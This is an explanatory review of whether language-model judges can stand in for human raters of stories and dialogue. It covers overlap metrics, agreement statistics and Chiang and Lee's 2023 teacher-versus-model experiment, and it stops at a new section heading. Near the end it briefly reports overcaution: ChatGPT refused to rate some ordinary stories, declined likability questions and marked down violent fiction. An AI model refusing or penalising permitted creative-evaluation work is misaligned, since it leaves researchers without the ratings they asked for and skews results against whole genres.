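# Can language models replace human evaluators of open-ended text? The evidence from stories and dialogue

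## Why people were asked to rate stories and dialogue, and how agreement with them is measured

Open-ended generation means producing text for which many different outputs can be good, such as a short story written from a one-line prompt or the next reply in a conversation. Developers of software that writes such text need to know whether a new version writes better than the last. Because a story, unlike a translation, has no source text to check it against, researchers have mostly relied on human evaluation, in which they pay people to read the output and rate it under written instructions.

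In early 2023, researchers began giving the same instructions they gave human raters to a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from very large collections of text to answer whatever a user types. A model that rates or compares texts this way is called an LLM judge. It costs far less than a person and finishes in hours. Whether its ratings can replace people's depends partly on how good people's ratings were, and those were less reliable than their reputation as the gold standard suggests.

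### Counting shared words

Researchers were looking for cheap substitutes for human ratings long before 2023. They usually used a reference-based metric, a formula that scores an output by its overlap with a human-written example called the reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the output's one-word runs that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the output is too short. If any share is zero, the whole score is zero unless the software adds a small correction. ROUGE comes from summarisation, and its common variant ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

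Both formulas assume that a good output resembles the reference, but in conversation it often doesn't. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while the model's reply accepts and adds that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words, so the model's reply scores 0 on BLEU. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) likewise explains that these metrics perform poorly in dialogue because many valid replies share few or no word sequences with the reference.

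Liu and colleagues also measured how closely automatic metrics match human ratings. They had 25 volunteers from a computer science department rate 100 replies from Twitter chat and 100 from technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale of 1 to 5. On the Twitter replies, the four-word version of BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.14 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. On the Ubuntu replies, no metric correlated significantly with the human ratings. Yet the average ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so the ratings had a consistent pattern that the metrics failed to capture.

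BLEU scores were also almost uncorrelated with human ratings of stories. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings for 2,000 stories by five models and found correlations of −0.02 for five-sentence stories and −0.05 for longer ones. For dialogue, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports strongly negative correlations of −0.88 for BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE-L, meaning that higher scores on these metrics went with lower human ratings.

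The newer *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU can predict users' preferences fairly well when language models write the references. It used about 900 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had picked a winner. With five references per question, BLEU picked the users' winner 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and 76.7% for a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score answers. The quality of the references mattered a lot. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU fell to 60.9%, worse than going by length. Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success to its rewarding correct facts and formats. The general instructions they tested often call for a particular fact or format, but story prompts seldom do.

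### What a human evaluation looks like

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) gives the fullest description of common practice before LLM judges. It surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to evaluate stories, puns, metaphors and similar text. More than half used a five-point Likert (rating) scale, usually with labels only at the two ends. Raters scored each text on separate dimensions, most often fluency or grammar, then overall quality and relevance to the prompt. They also scored stories for coherence and likability. The papers most often used three raters per text. Fourteen papers did not report how many raters they used, 32 did not report what qualifications they required, and 35 did not report the pay.

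HANNA, a collection of 1,056 rated stories from Chhun, Colombo and colleagues' *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), is a careful example of the type. It contains one human story and one story from each of ten systems for each of 96 prompts. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity, for $0.28 a task. They saw the human story next to the one they were rating. To catch workers who had not read the story, Chhun and colleagues asked for the name of the first character mentioned and discarded any judgment made in under 30 seconds.

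Instructions for raters have not changed much since. For *LLM Review* (2026), nine students rated science fiction stories on five criteria, each scored from 0 to 5. They were told that there were no right or wrong answers, and that they should rate each story as written and not spend time proofreading.

Human ratings can be expensive. The annotation for *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on training models to score stories, cost about $10,000, including the software platform the raters used. In a smaller experiment, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, which gave a language model the teachers' questions, Chiang and Lee (2023) paid one English teacher $140 to rate 200 stories and less than $5 for the best model they tried through OpenAI's paid interface.

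Repeating an evaluation is harder than paying for it. Chiang and Lee point out that it is difficult to hire the same people again, and that those who do return may rate differently because they have already done the task. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), one report from a project in which many laboratories rerun each other's human evaluations, attributes the difficulty to vague criteria combined with too little training of raters. Under those conditions nobody can tell whether two raters disagree about the text or about what "coherent" means. The reruns are now a regular exercise, and the 2025 round, described by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, was the first to add ratings by LLMs as a sanity check. The overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) raises a more basic doubt in passing, which is that a text may have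 no objective quality to measure.

The choice of rater also matters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites an earlier count in which 39% of papers used between one and five evaluators. It also cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text more by its form than by its content. Karpinska and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of rater directly.

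### Crowd workers against English teachers

They used 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short premises. For each prompt, they had one story by a person and one by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that they had trained further on the same collection. They cut all stories to at most 150 words. Three people rated each story by answering four questions, on grammar, coherence, relevance and likability, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

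The crowd workers in the main runs lived in English-speaking countries, had at least 1,000 accepted tasks behind them and an approval rate above 90%. Karpinska and colleagues ran the human stories on three different days with three different groups, and the GPT-2 stories with a fourth group. In a further run, workers saw the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt together and rated both. Three English teachers rated the 200 human stories and then, a week later, the 200 GPT-2 stories. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second batch. The mean scores were:

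| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Crowd, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowd, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, separate run | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
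| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When crowd workers saw human-written and GPT-2 stories separately, they did not reliably rate the human-written ones higher. The differences were statistically significant for coherence and relevance on day 1, relevance and likability on day 2, and only coherence on day 3. The teachers rated the human-written stories clearly higher on coherence, relevance and likability. They saw no difference in grammar, which is reasonable because GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences.

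One problem was that many workers barely read the stories. Amazon's timer recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. Dropping everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings on average. Ratings also depended on where the workers lived. A group from countries where English is not the main language gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence, below the 3.82 that the main crowd had given GPT-2. A researcher who compared those two scores would conclude that GPT-2 wrote more coherently than people.

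Some of the teachers' advantage over the crowd probably came from having seen both kinds of text rather than from expertise. The same three teachers rated the human stories and then the GPT-2 stories, so they applied one standard to both, whereas different crowd workers rated each batch. When the same crowd workers rated both stories side by side, they found the same three gaps as the teachers. In interviews, each teacher reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale; most crowd workers rated only one or two. Still, a second trio of certified teachers, whom Karpinska and colleagues hired on the freelance site Upwork, produced the same pattern, and experts were not much more expensive. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with the crowd, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 through Upwork.

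### Agreement between raters

The teachers agreed about the averages and much less about individual stories. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same text the same rating. The simplest measure is the share of texts on which all raters match exactly, but raters who hand out nothing except fours and fives will match often by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

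α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For ratings on a numerical scale, disagreement usually means the average squared difference between two scores. Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of scores that different raters gave the same text. Expected disagreement is the average over pairs drawn from all the scores, regardless of text. Alpha is 1 when raters always match, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that.

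The teachers' scores for GPT-2 stories show the effect of alpha's correction for chance agreement. All three teachers gave the same grammar score to 24.5% of the stories and the same relevance score to 25.5%, but alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. Almost every story got a high grammar score, so matches were likely by chance, while relevance scores covered the whole scale. For likability, the teachers' alpha was slightly below zero on both kinds of story.

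A low alpha can come from carelessness or from real differences in taste, and alpha alone doesn't distinguish between them. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 of their worst disagreements on grammar, coherence and relevance. About a fifth were lapses of attention, and after discussing the rest, the two reached consensus on 80% of the stories. The remaining disagreements arose because one teacher was stricter than the other. Differences in taste are harder to resolve through discussion. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters split four to three over one pair of stories, applying quite different standards in their written comments, but were unanimous about another pair. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites Amidei and colleagues (2019), who argue that low agreement may reflect variation in how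 people understand language, which training would not remove.

Expertise raises agreement in some settings. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists agreement figures from many studies of creative work, using kappa, a coefficient that also corrects for chance. When readers chose the better of two excerpts, kappa was 0.42 among people with graduate training in creative writing and 0.08 among lay readers. But kappa was only 0.19 among three comedians who rated the originality of jokes.

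High agreement also needs scrutiny. Guan and colleagues report alphas of 0.77 and 0.71 for their two sets of stories, far higher than any the teachers reached. They achieved this by rejecting every assignment in which a worker scored the human story below 4 or a deliberately damaged story above 2, so the remaining raters already shared the researchers' view of those two test stories. This rule removed 38.7% of assignments for the short stories and 75.4% for the long ones.

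Since 2023, there has also been a risk that a "human" rating comes from a chatbot. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had expert and general readers compare excerpts by people and by AI. It required a short written reason for every choice and screened those reasons for signs of AI writing.

### Correlation

Agreement is often too strict a test for comparing two evaluators. If a judge gives every story one point less than a teacher does, the two never agree on a score, yet they rank the stories identically. Correlation measures this similarity in ranking, which Chiang and Lee describe as whether one rater scores a story higher when the other does.

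Pearson's correlation r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each text, take how far its score lies above or below the average in the first set, do the same in the second set, and multiply the two deviations. Add up the products and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores, so it measures how consistently the two sets rise together, whether or not the relationship is a straight line. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of texts that both evaluators put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two evaluators order 70% of pairs the same way. Likert scores produce many ties, and common versions of tau adjust for them.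 Tau is usually lower than Pearson's or Spearman's correlation for the same data, so a 0.4 in one study may not mean the same level of agreement as a 0.4 in another that uses a different measure.

### Single texts and whole systems

One more choice affects the result even more than the choice of coefficient. Item-level correlation compares two sets of ratings text by text. System-level correlation first averages the ratings of all the texts that each system wrote, and then compares the averages. Take three systems with three stories each:

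| System | Human scores | Human average | Judge scores | Judge average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 4, 3, 5 | 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 3 | 3, 2, 4 | 3 |
| C | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |

The averages match, so the system-level correlation is 1. Across all nine stories, the overall average is 3 in both sets. To find the story-level correlation, we multiply each story's two deviations from that average and add up the products. Five stories add nothing because at least one of their deviations is zero. The first stories of A and C add 1 each, and the second and third stories of B subtract 1 each, so the sum is 0. The Pearson correlation is therefore 0, as are Spearman's and Kendall's. This judge would reliably show which system to use, but it wouldn't help predict which of the nine stories people liked. Within each system, it ranks the three stories in the reverse of the human order.

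Even "item-level" has more than one meaning. For their story-level figure, Chhun and colleagues correlate the scores of the different systems' stories for each prompt, then average the correlations over all prompts. If the systems' first, second and third stories in the table answered the same three prompts, this method would give a correlation of 1, because the judge and people both rank A above B and B above C for every prompt.

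Real metrics show the same gap between levels, though a smaller one. Chhun and colleagues tested 72 automatic metrics on HANNA. Story by story, most had a Kendall correlation with human ratings below 0.5, and many were below 0.3. Across the ten systems, most correlations were between 0.4 and 0.7, and the best metrics at this level were reference-based. Averaging over 96 stories cancels much of the error in single scores, but it leaves only ten points to correlate, and the correlations fell sharply when Chhun and colleagues removed a few systems. Metrics did worse on dialogue. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), word-overlap metrics could not reproduce the human ranking of even four sources of replies, one of them human.

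### What "replace" can mean

The claim that an LLM judge can replace human raters might mean that it reaches the same verdict as they do on which system is better. System-level correlation measures this, and it may be all that matters to a developer choosing between two versions of a model. Human raters do not always agree with their own earlier results, and the crowd raters of 2021 reached different verdicts on different days. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper on machine translation, argues that a human evaluation is of little use unless a second run would rank the systems in the same order.

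Agreement might mean that the judge rates single texts as people do. That is a harder test, and the nine-story judge fails it. This matters when someone uses the scores to pick the best of several drafts or to train a model on its own output. Noise in the human ratings limits how high an item-level correlation can go.

Replacement could also mean that human raters become unnecessary. A correlation alone can't establish this, because it only shows that a judge matched people's ratings of existing texts, and the next generation of systems may write quite differently. Chiang and Lee said from the start that they did not mean this. They recommended using a model for quick, cheap checks during a system's development and people for the evaluation before its release.

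## The 2023 experiment that gave a language model the teachers' questions

In January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University submitted a paper testing whether language models would rate stories as English teachers do. They gave four models the questions from an earlier experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, in which teachers had rated human-written stories above GPT-2's, but crowd workers who saw the two kinds separately had not reliably done so. Two of the four models scored the human stories higher on every dimension, as did a new panel of teachers.

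Chiang and Lee believed that nobody had proposed the idea before, although during the review they came across other groups trying something similar on other tasks. They published the paper in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto. Reviewers had asked for more evidence, so the final version also compares ratings story by story and includes a second panel of teachers. Readers can use these additions to judge how much the main result is worth.

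### Four hundred story openings

Chiang and Lee picked 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, the same collection of Reddit stories that Karpinska and colleagues had used. For each prompt they took the story a person had written and generated another with a medium-sized GPT-2 that they had trained further on the collection. They cut every story to under 150 words, ending on a full sentence. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018), which introduced the collection, gives the average story length as 734.5 words, so raters typically saw only the first fifth of what a person had written.

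The GPT-2 stories tend to become incoherent even at that length. One opens with a narrator who was found dead months ago, then drifts through thoughts about loneliness and walking. Another responds to a prompt about a form people must fill in before they may kill someone. It consists of quoted lines about a son, a doctor and some circumstantial evidence, and a reader can't tell who is speaking.

Three certified English teachers, hired through Upwork, rated all 400 stories from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, cohesiveness (which Karpinska and colleagues called coherence), likability and relevance. Each page of the form showed one story. The prompt appeared only at the bottom, just before the relevance question, so that it would not affect the other three ratings. The teachers did not know who had written the stories. They reported spending 6 to 10 hours in total, or roughly 55 to 90 seconds per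 story.

The four models were:

- T0, a freely downloadable model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which its developers had trained on many tasks phrased as instructions.
- text-curie-001 ("curie" from here on), one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, built to follow instructions. An outside estimate put it at about 6.7 billion parameters.
- text-davinci-003 ("davinci"), a stronger InstructGPT model, with an estimated 175 billion parameters.
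- ChatGPT, in the versions of 15 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, which Chiang and Lee used through its website.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Chiang and Lee collected three answers per question from T0, curie and davinci to stand in for three raters. They collected only one answer per question from ChatGPT because its website limited how many questions a user could ask.

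### Getting a score out of a sentence

The researchers kept the teachers' wording for the model. The prompt for cohesiveness began with a request to rate the story fragment and the usual warning that the researchers would reject work from anyone clearly spamming the task. The story followed, and then the question: "How well do the sentences in the story fragment fit together?" A note in brackets gave the scale as 1 to 5, with 1 the lowest.

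The teachers clicked one of five options, but the models replied in sentences, so Chiang and Lee had to extract the scores. For T0, curie and davinci, they deleted the strings "1-5", "out of 5" and "/5" and took the first number that remained. Without the deletions, a reply such as "on a scale of 1-5, I would give this a 4" would count as a 1. They kept the occasional half mark, such as 4.5. For ChatGPT, they read the replies themselves to find the scores.

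The other models answered each question separately, whereas ChatGPT answered all four questions about a story in one conversation. This resembles the teachers' form, but it also means ChatGPT's relevance score could depend on what it had just written about grammar.

### The average scores

Each cell below gives the mean for human stories, the mean for GPT-2 stories and, in brackets, the gap between them.

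| Rater | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 (0.20) | 4.29 / 3.19 (1.10) | 3.78 / 2.59 (1.19) | 3.35 / 2.38 (0.97) |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 (0.11) | 2.98 / 3.02 (−0.04) | 3.18 / 3.00 (0.18) | 2.93 / 2.82 (0.11) |
| curie | 3.19 / 3.23 (−0.04) | 2.82 / 2.82 (0.00) | 2.85 / 2.86 (−0.01) | 3.06 / 3.01 (0.05) |
| davinci | 4.22 / 4.07 (0.15) | 4.54 / 4.26 (0.28) | 3.99 / 3.84 (0.15) | 4.40 / 4.02 (0.38) |
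| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 (0.85) | 3.55 / 2.48 (1.07) | 2.44 / 1.59 (0.85) | 3.29 / 2.02 (1.27) |

Curie gave almost everything about a 3. T0 rated the human stories slightly higher on three dimensions, but the differences in grammaticality and relevance could easily be due to chance. For davinci and ChatGPT, the differences on all four dimensions were statistically significant. Chiang and Lee conclude that these two models rate stories as the teachers do, and that davinci gives more convincing results than Mechanical Turk workers would.

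The direction of the gaps supports them, but the sizes support them only for ChatGPT, and not on every dimension. On cohesiveness, the teachers rated the human stories 1.10 points higher than GPT-2's, ChatGPT rated them 1.07 higher, and davinci rated them 0.28 higher. On likability, the gap was 1.19 for the teachers and 0.15 for davinci. A developer who had only davinci's ratings would learn that people write better stories than this GPT-2, but would probably think the difference was small.

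This is partly because davinci rated nearly everything around 4. One way to adjust for that is to divide each rater's gap by the standard deviation of its scores, which measures how spread out they are. On likability, the result is about 1.0 for the teachers, 1.1 for ChatGPT and 0.4 for davinci. So even after this adjustment, davinci separates the two kinds of story less clearly than the teachers do. The exception is grammaticality, where davinci's adjusted gap is about twice the teachers' and ChatGPT's is nearly six times theirs.

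T0's likability gap, at 0.18, is slightly larger than davinci's, but davinci was more consistent. Its three answers about likability matched exactly for 68.5% of the human stories, compared with 7% for T0. With hundreds of ratings, a small but consistent difference easily reaches statistical significance. The significance tests therefore mostly show that davinci's preference was real, and provide little evidence about whether it was as strong as the teachers'.

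Chiang and Lee also note that davinci rates generously and ChatGPT harshly, and argue that this is harmless as long as the same evaluator rates all the systems being compared. That is right if the question is only which system is better. But this experiment compared only two systems, a crowd of Reddit writers and one GPT-2. T0 ordered them correctly on three of the four dimensions, though a coin flip would be right half the time on any one dimension.

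### Story by story

At the reviewers' request, Chiang and Lee checked whether davinci also agreed with the teachers about individual stories. For each story they averaged the three teachers' scores, averaged davinci's three answers, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two sets of averages. They did this separately for the human and the GPT-2 stories. Separating them was sensible, since a judge could get a respectable correlation over all 400 stories just by distinguishing the human stories from the GPT-2 stories.

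For comparison, they also calculated tau between each pair of teachers and averaged the three results. The last column in this table does not come from their paper.

| Dimension | Stories | davinci with the teachers' average | One teacher with another | Rough estimate: a fourth teacher with the teachers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Human | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Grammaticality | GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
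| Cohesiveness | Human | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Cohesiveness | GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Likability | Human | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Likability | GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Relevance | Human | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | GPT-2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

All of davinci's correlations are statistically significant. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means davinci and the teachers put 56% of story pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.43 means about 72%. Chiang and Lee call a tau of 0.3 or higher strong, following a rule of thumb from political science.

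Davinci's figures compare averages of three ratings, while the figures for pairs of teachers compare single ratings. Averaging removes some of the noise and so raises davinci's correlations. The two columns therefore don't show that davinci matches a teacher on relevance or beats one on likability.

A fairer benchmark would be a fourth teacher, compared with the average of the first three. Chiang and Lee did not hire one for this purpose, but a standard formula gives an idea of the result. If any two teachers correlate at r, an equally good fourth teacher should correlate with the average of three at

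√3 × r ÷ √(1 + 2r)

For r = 0.25 this is 0.35. The formula applies to Pearson's correlation when all the teachers' scores are equally spread, so with Kendall's tau the figures in the last column are only approximate. They still change the conclusion. By these figures, Davinci falls well short of a fourth teacher on grammaticality and cohesiveness, falls somewhat short on relevance, and does as well only on likability.

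Likability is also the attribute on which keeping up with the teachers means least, because they hardly agreed about it themselves. Their alpha was 0.08 on human stories and −0.21 on GPT-2 stories. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, cites a finding that correlations between an automatic judge and people can look artificially high when the people are very uncertain, as they are in a poorly specified, subjective task. The likability question, "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?", fits that description. In interviews afterwards, some of the teachers said they had tried to keep their own taste out of their ratings, while one had asked herself whether she personally enjoyed the story.

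The teachers' alpha for relevance was close to zero (0.05 and −0.03), yet any two of them ranked the stories fairly similarly, with a tau of about 0.4. This is probably because some teachers were much stricter than others, which lowers alpha but doesn't affect tau. Davinci's relatively good result on relevance therefore reflects agreement about which stories were more relevant. Relevance is probably the easiest of the four questions, since the teachers reported that they simply checked whether the story followed from the prompt.

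Chiang and Lee calculated these correlations only for davinci, not for ChatGPT, the model whose averages came closest to the teachers'.

### An easy contrast

The main result depends on GPT-2 being a poor writer. A judge can pass the test by noticing that a text becomes incoherent, without any finer sense of what makes a story good.

Language models that wrote better stories than Chiang and Lee's GPT-2 already existed. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) compared human stories with those of several models, including an early version of GPT-3 tested in March 2022. Crowd workers rated stories for 20 prompts from the same WritingPrompts collection. Three smaller models, trained on the collection as Chiang and Lee's GPT-2 was, scored between 2.63 and 3.08 for coherence, while the human stories scored 4.22. GPT-3, which had seen only three example stories, scored 4.67. It also scored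 significantly higher than the human writers on fluency, relatedness to the prompt, logic and interest.

So if the experiment had used GPT-3 stories instead of GPT-2 ones, preferring the human stories would not have been an obvious sign of a good judge. Xie and colleagues think part of GPT-3's lead came from their set-up. They had cut the human stories after ten sentences, often before any conclusion, and they think raters marked them down for it.

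Chiang and Lee made the same kind of cuts, which may have had the same effect on their human-written stories. In one of these, a character named Heaven holds a small black box that supposedly contains the secret of the universe. ChatGPT gave the story 3 for enjoyment, with the explanation that it ended abruptly and left questions open. A teacher who read this explanation objected that the text was only a fragment of what might be a longer piece.

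### The order of the stories

The teachers rated all 200 GPT-2 stories and then all 200 human ones, without a break. Karpinska and colleagues had collected ratings of the human stories first, then waited a week before the GPT-2 ones. Chiang and Lee omitted the break because they worried that the teachers' standards would shift during it. But people also adjust their standards while rating, and these teachers said they needed five to ten stories to settle on one. Reading 200 muddled GPT-2 stories first may have made ordinary human stories look very good.

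Unlike human raters, the models could not be influenced by the order of the stories, because they received each one separately. Chiang and Lee count this as an advantage, but concede that some people might prefer raters who can compare a story with the others they have read.

When reviewers asked why the stories had not been mixed, Chiang and Lee hired three new teachers and gave them all 400 in random order:

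| | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories, mixed order | 3.89 | 4.35 | 3.46 | 3.71 |
| GPT-2 stories, mixed order | 3.88 | 3.49 | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| Gap, mixed order | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| Gap, GPT-2 stories first | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.97 |

The three new teachers still preferred the human stories on three dimensions. They showed no overall preference on grammaticality, although two of them gave the human stories a higher average. The likability gap was less than half its earlier size, while the relevance gap grew. Because both the teachers and the order changed, it is impossible to tell which caused these differences.

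Either way, the teachers' ratings changed a good deal between panels. ChatGPT's likability gap of 0.85 is smaller than the first panel's and larger than the second's, so whether it underrates or overrates the human advantage depends on which three teachers one asks. The problem is worse for grammaticality. Three of the four panels found no real difference there, including both of Karpinska and colleagues' panels (the second gave human stories 4.28 and GPT-2 stories 4.25), but ChatGPT put the human stories 0.85 points ahead. If most teachers are right, that gap is an error, and it looks like agreement in the main table only because the first panel also happened to favor the human stories.

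ChatGPT's grammar ratings may have measured something different from the teachers' ratings. One teacher objected that ChatGPT counted punctuation mistakes, which she did not consider grammar. ChatGPT may also have marked down the grammar of stories that were confusing in other ways.

### What the teachers thought of ChatGPT's reasons

ChatGPT usually explained its scores and pointed to particular sentences in the story. Chiang and Lee showed the teachers its scores and explanations for four stories. Two were written by humans and two by GPT-2, and each pair had one high-scoring and one low-scoring story. To avoid prejudice against machines, they told the teachers that the ratings came from another teacher.

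They report that the teachers mostly agreed with ChatGPT's scores and found its explanations reasonable. The paper prints every response. Three teachers each judged four scores for each of four stories, which makes 48 verdicts. The teachers agreed in 30, disagreed in 16 and partially agreed in 2. They agreed in 11 of the 12 verdicts on relevance, but fully agreed in only 19 of the 36 on the other three dimensions. Many of the disagreements were small, such as a teacher giving a 4 where ChatGPT had given a 5.

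Other disagreements were more substantial. ChatGPT gave the GPT-2 story about the dead narrator full marks for cohesiveness and praised its clear narrative and sense of progression. One teacher accepted this, another would have given it a 4, and the third called the passage disjointed and listed the places where the sentences didn't connect. ChatGPT's explanation was fluent and would have suited many stories, but it didn't fit this one very well. Four stories are too few to show how often that happens, and without a human colleague's explanations for comparison, it's hard to know how much agreement to expect.

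ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate likability on the grounds that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, so Chiang and Lee regenerated the reply until it contained a number. ChatGPT refused to rate two stories at all because their content conflicted with OpenAI's policies, and Chiang and Lee left those stories out of its results.

The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT gave low likability scores to violent or rude stories, and they suspect that its safety training was the cause. In one human-written story, a sniper watches hotel rooms through a telescopic sight. ChatGPT gave it 1 for likability, citing the lack of plot, the grammatical errors, and the violence and prostitution. Two teachers agreed with the score, one because of how the story portrayed its characters. The third wanted to know whom the sniper was after and why. Human readers may dislike violent stories too, but a panel can include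 people with different tastes. If a single model with this bias did all the scoring, a system that writes crime fiction would lose points on every story.

### Cost, repeatability and advice

Hiring one teacher to rate 200 stories cost US$140, so the first panel of three cost $840 for all 400. Using Davinci to rate 200 stories cost less than $5. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a public list of retired models, gives Davinci's price as $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, $5 buys about 310 tokens for each of the 800 questions about 200 stories, roughly enough for the instructions, a 150-word story and a short answer. The teachers' ratings took over a week to collect, including recruitment, and the model's took a few hours.

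Chiang and Lee also expected a model's ratings to be easier to reproduce than a teacher's, since anyone can run the same model with the same settings. They added that this would no longer hold if the provider changed or withdrew the model. In July 2023, the month of the conference, OpenAI announced that it would retire curie and davinci, and it shut both down on 4 January 2024. The ChatGPT versions in the experiment were available only through a website that OpenAI kept updating. T0 is the only one of the four judges that researchers can still download and rerun, and it did not show a clear preference for human stories.

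Chiang and Lee tried davinci with slightly different instructions and settings and ran a second experiment on altered news headlines. They still recommended using a model for quick checks and people for the final evaluation, since people are the ones who will use the systems.

Using both human and model evaluators works best if the people don't see the model's scores first. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (2023), people rated texts while they could see a language model's evaluation. Their ratings agreed with each other more than usual, partly because they were willing to accept the model's judgments.

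## Correlation with existing human ratings of stories

Chiang and Lee had to pay teachers for every human rating they used. Researchers can test an LLM judge more cheaply on a meta-evaluation dataset, which is a set of texts that already have human ratings. The judge scores the texts, and researchers calculate the correlation between its scores and the human ones. Anyone can repeat the test with a newer judge.

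The drawback of using existing ratings is that the texts are fixed and become outdated. Two widely used story datasets, OpenMEVA and HANNA, date from 2021 and 2022, and the systems that wrote their stories were far weaker than today's.

### OpenMEVA and HANNA

OpenMEVA, the collection by Guan and colleagues, has two halves of 1,000 stories each. Stories in the first half are about 50 words long and continue an opening sentence from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. Those in the second half are about 250 words long and respond to premises from WritingPrompts. Each half has 200 inputs, and five systems each wrote one story per input. The systems range from an early neural network without pretraining to two versions of GPT-2.

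Raters gave each story a single score from 1 to 5 for overall quality, deducting points for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. The final score is the average of five ratings. Guan and colleagues did not ask about separate dimensions because earlier work had found that raters' scores on different dimensions tend to correlate. Only 46 of the 1,000 stories in the ROCStories half averaged above 4, and only 35 in the other half. A high correlation on OpenMEVA therefore mostly means that a judge can rank bad stories by quality.

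HANNA's raters answered six questions about each story:

- relevance: how well the story matches its prompt
- coherence: how much it makes sense
- empathy: how well the reader understood the characters' emotions
- surprise: how surprising the ending was
- engagement: how much the reader engaged with the story
- complexity: how elaborate the story is

Three raters scored each of the 1,056 stories on six dimensions, for a total of 19,008 ratings. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), which reuses HANNA to test newer judges, describes the raters as native English speakers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that they were crowd workers, not literary experts. Their agreement was only fair to moderate. They gave the human stories the highest average on every dimension. GPT-2 scored highest among the ten systems, so HANNA contains no machine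 stories better than those that Chiang and Lee's teachers easily marked down.

### ChatGPT against perplexity

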